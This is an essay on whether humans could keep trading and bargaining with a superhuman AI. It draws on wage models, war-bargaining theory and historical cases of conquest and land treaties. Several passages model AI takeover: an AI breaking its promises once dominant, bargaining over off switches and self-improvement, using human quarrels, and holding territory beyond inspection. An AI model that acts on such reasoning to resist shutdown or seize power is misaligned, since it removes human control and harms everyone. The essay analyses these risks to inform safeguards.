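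| | An hour of chip time is worth | A kilowatt-hour is worth | Robot costs | Keeping the person alive costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chips are scarce** | $5 | $0.10 | $51 | $4 |
| **Energy is scarce** | $0.10 | $5 | $51 | $200 |

The robot costs $51 in both cases. When chips are scarce, the AI gains by hiring a person at any wage below $51, and the person needs only $4 to live. When energy is scarce, the AI would still pay up to $51, but a person would need more than that to live. With these figures, a person can earn a living only while an hour of chip time is worth more than three kilowatt-hours.

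Smith accepts this too. If AI's owners could turn any amount of energy into computing power, they might bid up the price of energy until people could not afford food. He expects governments to prevent that. Two years later, he reposted the essay on his newsletter, Noahpinion, and described it as an argument for limiting the land and energy that data centres use. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* points out that this is a prediction about politics, and that the law of comparative advantage does not support it. The prediction also assumes that governments still control AI, so it does not apply to an AI that can defeat them.

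### What happened to the horses

Horses are the usual counterexample to the argument from comparative advantage. *Does the theory of comparative advantage apply to horses?*, a 2012 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, addresses why comparative advantage did not keep horses in work once tractors and cars arrived. The number of horses in the United States fell from about 20 million in the 1910s to fewer than 5 million by 1960, and owners sold many for slaughter.

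Smith thinks horses lost out because they competed with other things for scarce resources. They took up valuable city land for stables and a great deal of people's time. They also needed food, but this mattered less because food became cheaper. On this account, horses failed the same test as the worker in the energy example.

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* gives a different explanation. Ricardo's theory compares trade with being left alone, so it applies only to parties who can refuse a deal and live on what they produce themselves. Horses never had that choice. In Ricardo's example, England trades cloth for Portuguese wine. In the post's version, an English dictator conquers Portugal instead. He would still assign each country the work it did at the lowest opportunity cost, but he would decide whether the Portuguese got anything for it. Comparative advantage might therefore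 predict which jobs an AI would give people, but not whether it would pay them.

Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, thinks people are in a better position than horses were. An engine could replace a horse completely, while AI and people may remain good at different things. People can also use new tools that make their work more valuable, and they own the AI and can spend the profits on one another's services. These differences are real but matter less here, because an AI that could do every human job could use the same tools, and an AI with dominance would not have to remain anyone's property.

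### Why people don't trade with ants

The researcher Katja Grace argues that people don't trade with ants mainly because they can't talk to them. If they could, she says, they would gladly trade, since ants could clean places that are hard to reach, carry out surveillance, or leave a house in return for sugar. Pessimists often say that a superhuman AI would no more trade with us than we trade with ants, but an AI could explain its offers to people, so the comparison gives less reason for pessimism than it first seems to.

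Yudkowsky answers that communication is only one of the conditions for trade. The ants would also have to be the most efficient way to get the job done. He expects people not to meet this condition, because some technology could do anything a human does with fewer resources. For example, the machines in the film *The Matrix* could pay people to pedal generators, and some would accept, but there are more efficient ways to make electricity.

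This is a good answer for the long run. Ants would be useful to us partly because we cannot build a reliable robot of that size, whereas an advanced AI might be able to build a better worker than a human. But "fewer resources" does not specify which resources. The robot in the earlier example used a quarter of the energy a person did, yet it still cost more when chips were scarce.

Grace's explanation fits other animals less well. People communicate with dogs and horses well enough to train them, yet they own these animals and seldom bargain with them. Even with ants, some trades would depend on the ants' power to hurt. A householder would trade with ants to keep them out of the kitchen only because they can be a nuisance there.

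### Could wages fall below the cost of living?

In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett (2025) argues that people could keep a comparative advantage and still earn too little to eat. He treats AGI as a huge increase in the number of workers. Even if machines and buildings multiplied at the same rate, the amount of land would stay fixed, so each worker would have less of it and would produce less.

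He uses a standard formula for an economy's output,

**Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ,**

where L is labour, K is capital such as machines and buildings, W is land, and A is the level of technology. The exponents add up to 1, and in a competitive market each is the share of income that goes to that input. Suppose land's share, c, is 0.1. If labour and capital both grow a thousandfold while land and technology stay the same, wages fall by a factor of 1,000⁰·¹, which is about 2. If land's share is 0.3, they fall by a factor of about 8.

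Better technology can make up the loss. In the first case, it would only have to double productivity. Barnett thinks AI-driven invention might keep wages high for many years, but he doubts it could do so indefinitely. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per worker by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

In the past, wages could not stay below the cost of living for long, because people died and workers became scarcer. AIs would remove that floor, because they would keep working as long as their earnings covered their energy, which might cost much less than a human needs to live. Barnett puts the chance of human wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These are personal guesses and do not come from his formula.

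Critics objected that AI is a kind of capital, and that more capital has usually raised wages. That was true of machines that needed human operators, but it is less obvious for a machine that can also replace the operator. Critics also called Barnett's warnings about starvation misleading, since he thinks people might live comfortably on investments, welfare payments or charity. That is a reasonable complaint about human welfare, but whether people live on wages or on these other sources matters a great deal for cooperation, because someone living on investments gives an AI no reason to keep dealing with them.

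### Why the wage models disagree

*The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, by the economist Philip Trammell, explains much of the disagreement. Full automation would greatly increase output and greatly reduce the share that goes to workers. Wages depend on both, so they could rise or fall. The table uses three of his formulas, in their simplest form. In each case, the economy starts with equal amounts of machines (K) and labour (L) and a wage set at 100, and the amount of machines then increases a hundredfold.

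| Output | Assumption | New wage |
|---|---|---|
| (√K + √L)² | Machines can do everything, but people still add something different | 550 |
| K + L | Machines replace people perfectly | 100 |
| √(K + L) | Machines replace people perfectly, and a scarce resource limits growth | 14 |

In the first two rows, doubling both machines and labour doubles output, which economists call *constant returns to scale*. In the third, output less than doubles because something else, such as land, has run short. Trammell points out that with constant returns, electricity would become more valuable because of what robots could do with it. A robot costing a few cents an hour in electricity would therefore not necessarily drag human wages down to a few cents, though people often assume it must. He thinks constant returns are a fair approximation for now, since only a small share of income goes to natural resources.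 Barnett largely agrees about what conditions would make wages fall but thinks they are more likely to arise than Trammell does.

Even with constant returns, wages can fall if investors can choose between kinds of machines. In another of Trammell's examples, some machines work alone and others are tools for human workers. If the machines that work alone improve much faster, investors shift money into them and workers have fewer tools. If tools and labour contribute equally to what workers produce, a tenfold improvement in the machines that work alone cuts the wage to a tenth.

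Restrepo (2025) reaches a more hopeful result about wages in *We Won't be Missed*. In his model, AI can do every job, but each job takes some computing power, and the supply of computing power grows without limit. A worker eventually earns at most what it would cost to do the same work by computer. Suppose 100 workers each do work that would take 5 units of computing power, and each unit produces $10,000 a year. Each worker earns $50,000. If the economy has 500 units of computing power, workers receive half of all income. If it has 499,500 units, they still earn $50,000 each but receive only a thousandth of the total.

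Restrepo also explains why the AI would not leave essential jobs to people, even though comparative advantage might suggest it would. If only people produced food, for example, its supply would stay fixed while everything else grew, and the shortage would hold back the whole economy, so using computing power for farming would eventually become profitable. People might keep some less essential work, such as crafts or hospitality, but their wages could never rise above the cost of automating it.

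Restrepo's model assumes constant returns. Neil Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, question this because AI would have to replace materials, space and energy as well as labour, or shortages of them could limit growth. They also doubt that workers would necessarily gain. Restrepo finds that average wages would be higher than in an economy with no automation, but today's workers already benefit from partial automation, so further automation could still leave them worse off.

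In two other models, AI's effect on human wages depends on what each model holds fixed. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI that replaces labour perfectly lowers wages if the amount of other capital stays the same. If other capital receives a third of income, adding AI equal to seven times the human workforce would make total labour eight times as large and halve the wage. If other capital also grew eightfold, the wage would not fall. In *The Future of Work and Capital* (2025), human wages fall relative to what AI earns when AI can easily replace people, but AI can raise human wages when the two complement each other.

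### Which resource runs short

Smith's main evidence that computing power will stay scarce is the rising cost of chip factories. A rule of thumb called Rock's law says this cost doubles every four years, while energy prices have changed little. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian add that processor performance per dollar improved by 48% a year in 1994–2004 but only 8% a year in 2008–2013.

Software, by contrast, has been making AI cheaper. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Epoch AI also estimates that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million copies of a leading model at once, or billions of copies of more efficient ones. If the robot in the earlier example needed 13 times less chip time, its cost would drop from $51 to about $5, slightly more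 than the person's $4. Smith would reply that each hour of chip time could then do 13 times as much elsewhere and would become more valuable, but this is true only if there is enough valuable work left to use the extra capacity.

The supply of chips also depends on how AI makes them. As long as something specific to chipmaking limits production, such as rare expertise or slow construction, people do not compete with AI for it and can still sell their labour. An AI that could build its own chip factories might remove those limits one after another. Production would then be limited by land, energy and raw materials, which people also need. A lasting rise in the price of electricity and farmland relative to the price of chip time would be a useful warning sign, especially if data centres were outbidding farms and homes.

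## Whether agreements can hold while power is shifting

Even people with nothing left to sell might be able to keep the peace with a powerful AI by letting it have most of what they own. War destroys things that either side could have used, so both should prefer some division of them to fighting. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) showed that such settlements exist under very broad conditions. He found essentially two reasons why rational leaders still fail to reach one: each side may hide its true strength or resolve, or one side may be unable to commit to keeping the deal.

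### Why a deal usually exists

Salib and Goldstein give an example in which humans and AIs compete for a stock of resources. War would destroy 20% of it, and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side therefore expects 40% from war, and both do better under any division that gives each more than 40%. They can bargain over the 20% that war would have destroyed.

Now suppose that the AI would win 95% of the time and that war would destroy only 2%. The AI expects 95% of the remaining 98%, or 93.1%, and humans expect 4.9%. Both sides still gain from any deal that leaves humans with between 4.9% and 6.9%.

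If p is the AI's chance of winning a war and d is the share of the stakes that war would destroy, the expected payoff from war is p(1 − d) for the AI and (1 − p)(1 − d) for humans. These add up to 1 − d whatever p is, so the two sides always have d left to bargain over. Unequal power gives the weaker side worse terms but does not rule out a deal.

The terms may still be very bad for humans. If the AI were certain to win and war destroyed 2% of the economy, humans would keep between nothing and 2%, and would accept this under threat. But in an economy a hundred times as large as today's, 2% would be twice what humanity has now.

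### When the two sides disagree about who would win

A deal can become impossible if each side overestimates its chances of winning a war. Suppose war would destroy 20% of what is in dispute, the winner would take the rest, and each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning. Each then expects war to yield 56% of the original total, and no division can give both of them that much.

In the lopsided case, where war destroys only 2% of what is at stake, a much smaller error is enough to rule out a deal. If the AI puts its chance of winning at 95% and humans put theirs at 8% instead of 5%, the AI will want at least 93.1% and humans at least 7.8%, which is more than there is to share. Less destructive wars leave less room for such errors. The two estimates can add up to 125% before a deal becomes impossible if war destroys 20%, but only to about 102% if it destroys 2%.

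Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, expects large mistakes in judging who would win a war between humans and AI. Nobody knows how to turn an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into its chance of winning, and there has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from. Biological weapons might do nothing to software, while the AI might fight mainly over computer networks. People who think of AI as just a tool may assume that they cannot lose. Each side also has a reason to bluff, and bluffs are harder to detect when neither side can measure the other's strength.

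Goldstein accepts that two sides could find the outcome hard to predict and still agree on the odds. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

Better tests of AI would make these mistakes less likely, but knowing an opponent better does not always bring peace. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that Britain became less willing to make concessions to Hitler in the 1930s as it grew surer of what he wanted. A few days before the war, the British foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote of Hitler's ambitions in the east that he saw no way "of accommodating him".

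### A promise that the stronger side would break

A *commitment problem* arises when both sides would prefer a deal to war, but one of them will later be able and willing to break the deal. An invented case shows how this can cause a war that everyone expects.

Suppose a resource yields 1 in each of ten periods. A war would destroy 20% of the remaining yields, and the winner would take the rest. Humans have a 50% chance of winning now, but only a 5% chance from the next period on.

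If the two sides fight now, each expects 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4. If they share equally for all ten periods, each gets 5, so both would prefer to share. But by the second period, the AI could expect 0.95 × 0.8 × 9 = 6.84 from war, compared with 4.5 from continuing to share equally. It would demand new terms, and if humans refused, they could expect only 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 a period.

| What humans do | Worth to humans |
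|---|---|
| Share equally throughout, if the AI can bind itself | 5 |
| Fight now | 4 |
| Wait, and later get the best terms the AI would accept | 3.16 |
| Wait, and later get the worst terms humans would accept | 1.36 |

The last two figures assume that the AI gives humans the whole first yield to persuade them to wait. After that, the worst terms give humans 0.04 a period and the best give them 0.24, because the AI could get 0.76 by fighting. Humans would do better by attacking at once than by accepting even the best terms, so they attack.

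The AI loses too, because it gets 4 from the war when it could have had 5 from sharing. So it would gain from anything that stopped it from breaking its promise later. Powell finds the same mechanism in Acemoglu and Robinson's account of voting reform, where the poor could not trust the elite to go on paying them.

### Sudden and gradual shifts

Powell gives a general condition for a single, permanent shift in power. If the two sides are patient and the game has no last period, war is certain when

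**Δ(1 − d) > d,**

where Δ is the fall in the declining side's chance of winning. The left-hand side is what the declining side loses by fighting later instead of now, and the right-hand side is what peace saves. In the case above, 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36, which is more than 0.2. The table gives the largest fall that still leaves peace possible.

| Share that war destroys | Largest fall that leaves peace possible |
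|---|---|
| 2% | 2 percentage points |
| 10% | 11 points |
| 20% | 25 points |
| 40% | 67 points |
| 50% | Any fall |

Peace is again harder to keep when war would be less destructive. If an AI could win without damaging anything it wanted, humans would have a reason to attack at the first sign that it was gaining on them. A fall smaller than the one in the table does not guarantee peace, because the declining side may still expect poor terms later.

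The speed of the shift matters as well. Suppose in the ten-period case, humans' chance of winning falls by five points a period, from 50% in the first period to 5% in the tenth. Fighting in the first period gives them an expected 4, while waiting one period and then fighting gives them 0.45 × 0.8 × 9 = 3.24. The AI can make up the difference by giving them 0.76 now. It can do the same in every later period, giving them 0.68 in the second, 0.60 in the third, and so on. The AI never has to promise anything for the future, because humans could still fight if it stopped giving them these amounts.

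Humans avoid a war this way and receive 4 in total, but they receive only 0.04 in the last period. A gradual shift in power can therefore preserve peace while humans go from an almost equal bargain to submission.

### Why human and AI power might shift suddenly

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect large shifts. AI systems improve fairly predictably as developers use more data and computing power, and companies have a financial reason to keep adding both. Some abilities have appeared suddenly as systems grew. AI may also increasingly help improve AI, so each advance speeds up the next.

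These are reasons to expect rapid progress in AI, but its chance of winning a war could rise more slowly. A system that became much better at research overnight would still need weapons, machines and electricity, and acquiring them might take years. The danger would come sooner if people had already connected AI to armies and power grids.

Goldstein's historical examples include Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which aimed to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons. He also cites the view that Germany went to war in 1914 to stop Russia from growing stronger. These examples show that fear of a rising power can lead to an attack, but not how often such fear exists without leading to one.

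Some deals would themselves shift power. Israel and its neighbours could not easily bargain over the Golan Heights, because whoever held the high ground would be stronger in the next dispute. Goldstein thinks bargaining over off switches or an AI's right to improve itself would raise the same problem. Accepting an off switch would weaken the AI and let humans demand more, while improving itself a little would make it a little stronger.

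An off switch cannot be divided, but Powell shows that even something indivisible leaves room for a deal. The two sides could draw lots, with the same odds each would have in a war, and avoid the destruction. The obstacle is that the loser would have to accept the result.

Humans and AI might also find it hard to limit a war once it started. Armies have often spared cities or avoided certain weapons because each side expected the other to do the same. Goldstein points out that this restraint relies on the two sides having similar things to lose. An AI may have no civilians it wants humans to spare, and its data centres may stand in human cities. He suggests giving AIs their own territory, such as Antarctica, so that both sides would have a border to respect. But an AI with its own territory might be harder to inspect or switch off.

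### When to grant AI rights

Salib and Goldstein argue that humans should grant AIs rights before any AI becomes strong enough to threaten them, and ideally as soon as AIs can use contracts to their own benefit. Humans could take everything a weak AI produced, so they would give something up by sharing it. That sacrifice would make it easier for later AIs to believe that humans meant to cooperate. The best objection they can think of is that people might find it hard to withdraw the rights once AIs were part of everyday life.

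An early grant might calm an AI that feared humans, but it would not solve the commitment problem in the ten-period case. Humans attack in that case because they expect the *AI* to break its word, and showing that humans are sincere does not change what the AI will want when it is stronger.

Trade might help keep the peace. Suppose it adds 0.5 a period for as long as the peace lasts. Humans who waited could get as much as 1.5 + 9 × 0.74 = 8.16, well above the 4 they expect from fighting. But if the AI later kept all the gains for itself, humans would get at most 1.5 + 9 × 0.04 = 1.86. So trade makes peace possible, but humans would still attack if they expected harsh enough terms.

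### A race between states

Governments could face the same problem with one another even if every AI did what its owners wanted. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to governments and concludes that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of war shortly before one state develops superintelligence.

In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. The case for racing other states to superintelligence assumes that the first state to have it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that racing would be self-defeating even if both assumptions are true.

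A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its ability to retaliate would have a reason to attack while it still could. It might strike only data centres or chip factories, hoping to keep the war small. It might also steal the research, which would end the leader's advantage. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the states that were behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. A state that avoided these dangers could still lose control of its AI, or the few people who controlled the AI could gain power over everyone else in the country.

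They therefore think that each state would prefer mutual restraint to winning the race. They call this a *trust dilemma*, another name for a stag hunt. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. If only one state races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state does better to hold back unless it thinks the other is at least 89% likely to race.

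The result depends on how much a state values being the only winner. If that were worth 9 instead of 2, a state would race if it thought the other was more than 50% likely to race. If it were worth 12, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma and both states would race. A government confident of controlling its AI and surviving an attack might well value winning alone that highly.

In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, restraint requires much more trust. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it. It also thinks China is 20% likely to build superintelligence if the United States does not, and that this would be just as bad as losing control. The United States then does better to build. Restraint would become the better choice only if inspections or other assurances lowered its estimate of the chance that China builds to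 below 10%.

A promise to share the benefits of superintelligence relies on a state to keep its word after it has gained a decisive advantage. An agreement that nobody will build superintelligence avoids this major weakness by preventing any state from gaining that advantage.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states deter one another's bids for dominance by threatening sabotage. This would in effect turn the danger that Katzke and Futerman describe into a means of enforcement, because a state would have little reason to start a project that its rivals would sabotage.

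The ten-period case can show when such a threat would be believable. Suppose a declining state is in the position of the humans, and successful sabotage would keep the two sides equal, so that each got 5. If sabotage fails, the declining state gets the worst terms, worth 1.36. Either way, retaliation reduces its payoff by 0.5. Trying sabotage is then better for the state than doing nothing if the chance of success is above about 14%. But sabotage is better than all-out war, which is worth 4, only if that chance is above about 86%.

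So the threat of sabotage may be credible and still be dangerous. If a state doubted that sabotage would work, it might go straight to war. It would also have to judge when to act, since attacking too early could start a conflict over a harmless project, and attacking too late would mean facing a rival that was already dominant. Katzke and Futerman note that tight security tends to concentrate a project in a few places, which makes it an easier target for a single attack. A project spread over many sites, or one that relied more on better software than on huge data centres, would be harder to stop.

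### What could bind a rising power

Inspections can show whether a state is keeping an agreement not to build a weapon, but they may also reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because of this tradeoff. Inspections are most practical when a weapon is easy to tell apart from civilian technology and the economy does not depend on it. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, because it would need enormous data centres that other states could see. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips could also help check compliance.

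They accept that a treaty covering all AI would probably fail because military and civilian uses are so hard to separate. A narrower treaty would still have to distinguish a superintelligence project from a company training a large commercial model. They also concede that making this distinction would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power. Inspections protect the other parties only if they reveal a breach while those parties can still respond.

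Shared control could make an agreement harder to break. Katzke and Futerman mention proposals for a single international project, which might prevent any one government from using superintelligence against the rest. The people running the project would still need some check on their power. If an AI had its own goals, humans might keep control of its electricity supply or the factories that made its chips.

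Such safeguards could work without preserving equality. If they left humans with a 30% chance of winning instead of 5% in the ten-period case, the best terms available later would make waiting worth 1 + 9 × 0.44 = 4.96 to humans. That is more than the 4 humans could expect from attacking at once, so peace would again be possible.

Slower growth in AI power would help by giving the AI time to compensate humans as power shifts. Goldstein proposes limiting how fast AI improves and how far it can be used to improve other AI. Salib and Goldstein suggest that the law could also forbid AIs from getting better at some of the jobs that people still do best, so that both sides keep a reason to trade. Humans could also try to become stronger at the same pace as AI, since the difference in power is what matters.

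Keeping up would require spending on defence, however, and Powell shows that the cost of deterrence can itself lead to war. Suppose the two sides in the ten-period case stay equal, but each has to spend 0.15 a period on defence. Each is then left with 0.35 a period, or 3.5 in total, which is less than the 4 it could expect from a war that removed the threat for good.

A state that slowed its own AI would also worry about rivals that did not, so any bargain with AI that relied on slower growth would probably need an agreement among states first.

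## What history shows about order under great inequality of power

Weak peoples have lived beside much stronger ones throughout recorded history. Some strong neighbours destroyed the weak, others taxed them, and others left them alone, so choosing cases selectively can support almost any conclusion. The cases are more useful for working out what the strong side wanted, what it feared, and who bore the losses when it went to war.

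### Melos

In 416 BC, during its war with Sparta, Athens sent a fleet against Melos, a small island that had tried to stay neutral. The historian Thucydides presents the negotiations as a dialogue, though much of the wording is probably his own. The Athenian envoys refuse to discuss justice, which they say matters only between equals, while "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must". They say the Melians can keep their land by becoming allies and paying tribute.

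The Melians appeal to Athens's own interests. They say that Athens might one day need fair dealing for its own protection, that an attack on a neutral would turn other neutrals into enemies, and that Sparta would come to help. The Athenians reply that their subjects would take mercy for weakness. Melos refused the terms and Sparta sent no help. After a siege, the Athenians killed the men and enslaved the women and children.

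The Melian dialogue is the oldest well-known statement of the claim that fair dealing needs equal power, but Athens offered Melos the chance to submit before destroying it. The episode also shows that a strong party's concern for its reputation can hurt the weak. In Vanderschraaf's game, onlookers punish anyone who mistreats a helpless person, but Athens's onlookers were its own subjects, and it wanted them to see what happened to people who resisted.

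Athens was not dominant either. It lost the war twelve years later, and the historian Xenophon writes that the Athenians then feared they would be treated as they had treated the Melians. The Melians had been right about this risk, which the Athenians had been willing to take. Sparta spared the Athenians, and a Spartan commander took the surviving Melians home.

### Mexico and Peru

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, far too few to conquer an empire of millions. He allied with peoples who hated the Aztecs, above all the Tlaxcalans, and tens of thousands of these allies fought in the final siege of the Aztec capital in 1521. Smallpox had reached the city the year before and killed a large part of its population, including the emperor.

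Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa in 1532. Atahualpa had just won a civil war, and many of the Incas' subjects and defeated rivals sided with the Spaniards. Atahualpa paid an enormous ransom in gold and silver for his freedom, but Pizarro had him executed anyway.

The ransom is a clear case of someone breaking a promise to a victim he no longer feared. But the peoples the Spanish conquered were not helpless. The Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital in 1520 with heavy losses, and he would probably have failed without his allies. Hobbes expected the weak to combine against the strongest man. In Mexico they combined against the strongest power they knew, the Aztecs, and the Spanish ended up ruling all of them. An AI that could not defeat humanity might gain from human quarrels in the same way, and the humans who helped it might have good reasons at the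 time.

### The Moriori

The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand, had a law against killing that they traced to a sixteenth-century chief, Nunuku-whenua. In late 1835 about 900 people from two Māori tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, arrived with muskets. The Moriori outnumbered them, but a council of elders decided to keep Nunuku's law and offer to share the islands. The newcomers killed about 300 Moriori and enslaved the rest, and by the 1860s more than 1,500 Moriori had died.

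Nunuku's law had kept the peace for centuries among people who all accepted it, but it gave them no protection against people who did not. The Moriori had more people, so the difference in power came from weapons and the willingness to use them.

A few years later the two conquering tribes fought each other over land and access to visiting whaling ships. They seem to have held back because many had relatives on the other side. But they were also about equally well armed, so it is unclear how much of their restraint came from kinship and how much from fear.

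### Raid or trade in North America

North America gives a longer record, in which settlers and Native Americans bargained over land as their relative power changed. Anderson and McChesney's *Raid or Trade?* (1994) used this record to build an economic model of when settlers bought land and when they fought for it. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' summary of the article, Anderson and McChesney wanted to explain why warfare increased if both sides preferred a settlement.

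As in Fearon's account of bargaining, both sides can gain by avoiding a war, but neither will accept terms worse than what it expects from fighting. The likely result of a war therefore affects the price of land even when nobody fights.

To illustrate the effect on the price, suppose a piece of land is worth 100 to settlers and 80 to the tribe living on it, and a war would cost the tribe 10.

| Settlers' chance of winning | Cost of war to settlers | Lowest price the tribe would accept | Highest price settlers would pay |
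|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| 90% | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| 99% | 1 | 0 | 2 |

In the first row, the tribe expects 0.5 × 80 − 10 = 30 from a war, and the settlers expect 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40. The settlers would therefore pay up to 100 − 40 = 60 to get the land without fighting. In the last row, they would pay almost nothing. A peaceful sale is possible in every row, but only in the first could the tribe hold out for a substantial price.

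The early colonial record fits the top of the table. In *The Dark Side of Efficiency*, the legal scholar Eric Kades writes that New England's colonists acquired most of the region's Native land in their first century but fought only two wars in that time. One of them, King Philip's War in 1676, damaged or destroyed over half the towns in Plymouth Colony and killed one in twelve of its men. In 1783 George Washington advised Congress to buy land because it would cost less than war. Kades also cites the historian Richard White, who found that Europeans and tribes around the Great Lakes accommodated each other while neither could get its way by force, and that this ended when the tribes lost the power to insist on it.

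Disease destroyed much of that power. Kades cites an estimate that New England's Native population fell from 70,000 in 1600 to under 12,000 in 1675. Settlement also drove away the game that tribes hunted, which made the land less valuable to them and cheaper to buy.

### Treaties, battles and prices

Anderson and McChesney compared the number of treaties with the number of battles, and Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* quotes a newspaper summary of their work. Treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and after the Civil War the number of battles rose sharply while treaties stopped. Birzer (2017), in *Terry Anderson's SOVEREIGN NATIONS OR RESERVATIONS (1995)*, quotes a regression from Anderson's later book in which the Mexican War of the 1840s added almost 11 battles a year and the Civil War about 25.

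These counts have weaknesses. Friedman (2014) warns that many small fights in these wars probably went unrecorded. American Indian magazine's *1871* puts the number of treaties ratified between 1778 and 1868 at about 368. Congress ended formal treaty-making in 1871, but the government went on making agreements with tribes under other names, so a count of treaties alone exaggerates the break.

The terms of the treaties changed before the number of battles did. *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential* (Spirling, 2014) describes using software to compare the language of about 600 treaties and agreements from 1784 to 1911 and place them on a scale of harshness. They became harsher in the 1820s, as the United States grew stronger and the tribes weaker, and the 1871 reform made little difference to how harsh they were. So for about two decades treaties still outnumbered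 battles while the tribes got worse and worse terms. *The elasticity of force* (Wood, 1992), a thesis on the same treaties, likewise concludes that the government used its military superiority to pay less for land.

Spirling concludes that particular institutions matter little to the weaker party when the other side has overwhelming power. This counts against proposals to use law to protect people from AI, or AI from people. But the reform he studied gave the House of Representatives a say in agreements without giving tribes a new way to enforce them, so it is a weak test of what enforceable rights could do.

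Another important legal rule came from *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), in which the Supreme Court held that only the federal government could acquire land from tribes. Kades argues that this kept prices low by preventing settlers from bidding against one another. A weak seller gains from having several strong buyers, even if it could not resist any of them. If powerful AIs agreed to deal with humans through a single buyer, humans could lose that protection without any AI becoming stronger.

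### Who paid for the wars

In the model, both sides can do better by bargaining than by fighting, so growing American power should have made land cheaper without causing more wars. Anderson and McChesney's main explanation for the wars is that the burden of fighting shifted away from the people who wanted war. Settlers who relied on a local militia had to risk their own lives. After the Mexican War, a standing army did more of the fighting at taxpayers' expense, and its officers could win promotion by going to war.

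Candela and Geloso (2020), in *Trade or raid*, restate the point using a small group that gains from violence and a larger population that shares the cost. Suppose a war would cost $20,000 and win 100 settlers land worth $10,000. If the settlers pay for it themselves, each gains $100 and loses $200, so they buy the land instead. If a million taxpayers pay, each loses two cents, too little for most of them to object, and the settlers push for war.

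Their main case is Acadia, in what is now Atlantic Canada, where French settlers and the Mi'kmaq lived in peace for more than a century until the British deported most of the settlers in 1755. Neither people had a state strong enough to fight on its behalf, and both made decisions by broad consensus. In Quebec, by contrast, the French Crown sent 1,200 soldiers in 1665 to a colony of 3,215 people, and the soldiers campaigned against the Mohawks. But Acadia is only one case, and the peace there may have another explanation. The Acadians farmed marshes they had drained behind dykes, so they took little land that the Mi'kmaq used.

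Candela and Geloso also mention apparent counterevidence from Canada. Before 1867 Britain paid for troops there, yet conflict was rarer than in the United States. But Britain also set the policy, so the government that paid for a war also decided whether to fight it.

Several other things changed along with the army. The frontier reached the Great Plains. Kades, citing Anderson and McChesney's article, notes that some tribes there had no leaders who could commit their warriors to a deal. Railways and the telegraph made it easier to move troops. We therefore can't tell from a jump in battles after two wars how much of the increase came from the army's own interests. The libertarian Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West* puts nearly all the blame on the federal government and the railway companies it subsidised, which goes further than the battle counts can support.

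AI could shield the people who decide on war from its harms more thoroughly than a standing army could. A government whose machines did the fighting would risk few of its own citizens' lives, even if war remained just as destructive for everyone else.

### What happened between the battles

Kades objects that "raid or trade" is a false choice. American negotiators mixed purchases with bluffs, bribes, fraud and threats, and moved from cheaper methods to more expensive ones as they needed to. He illustrates the bargaining with these payoffs:

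| | Tribe is tough | Tribe is conciliatory |
|---|---|---|
| **United States is tough** | US 2, tribe 0 | US 9, tribe 1 |
| **United States is conciliatory** | US 3, tribe 7 | 5 each |

The payoffs are in the same order as in the snowdrift game. Each side wants the other to give way but would rather give way than fight. The United States would win any war, but a tribe would get 7 out of 10 if it could convince the United States that the tribe would fight regardless. So superior strength doesn't settle who gives way. Kades argues that threats and displays of force served to convince the tribes to give way.

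*Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism* (Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo, 2020) includes coercion in its model. Settlers first choose how much violence to use, and the tribe chooses how much to resist. The settlers then offer a price, and the two sides go to war if the tribe refuses it. In this model, settlers use violence before the negotiation because it lowers the price they have to offer, so counting only battles would make a coerced sale look peaceful.

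Two of their results bear on dealings with AI. A tribe that depends more on the settlers' economy is less likely to end up in all-out war, because it values what the settlers offer, so dependence can bring both peace and weakness. And when outside supporters make it easier for the tribe to resist, settlers use less violence and pay more. A weak party can therefore gain from allies who make it harder to mistreat, even if they are far too few to win a war.

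Some of the purchases brought the tribes little. According to the Independent Institute, the Santee Sioux sold 24 million acres in 1851 for $1.41 million but did not receive the promised payments. Settlers kept arriving, a crop failed in 1862, and the Sioux went to war to recover the land. The government defeated them within about a month and hanged 38 men. The Encyclopedia of the Great Plains says that negotiators often obtained consent to treaties only through fraud and duress, and that impoverished tribes rarely had any choice but to sell.

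### When the strong held back

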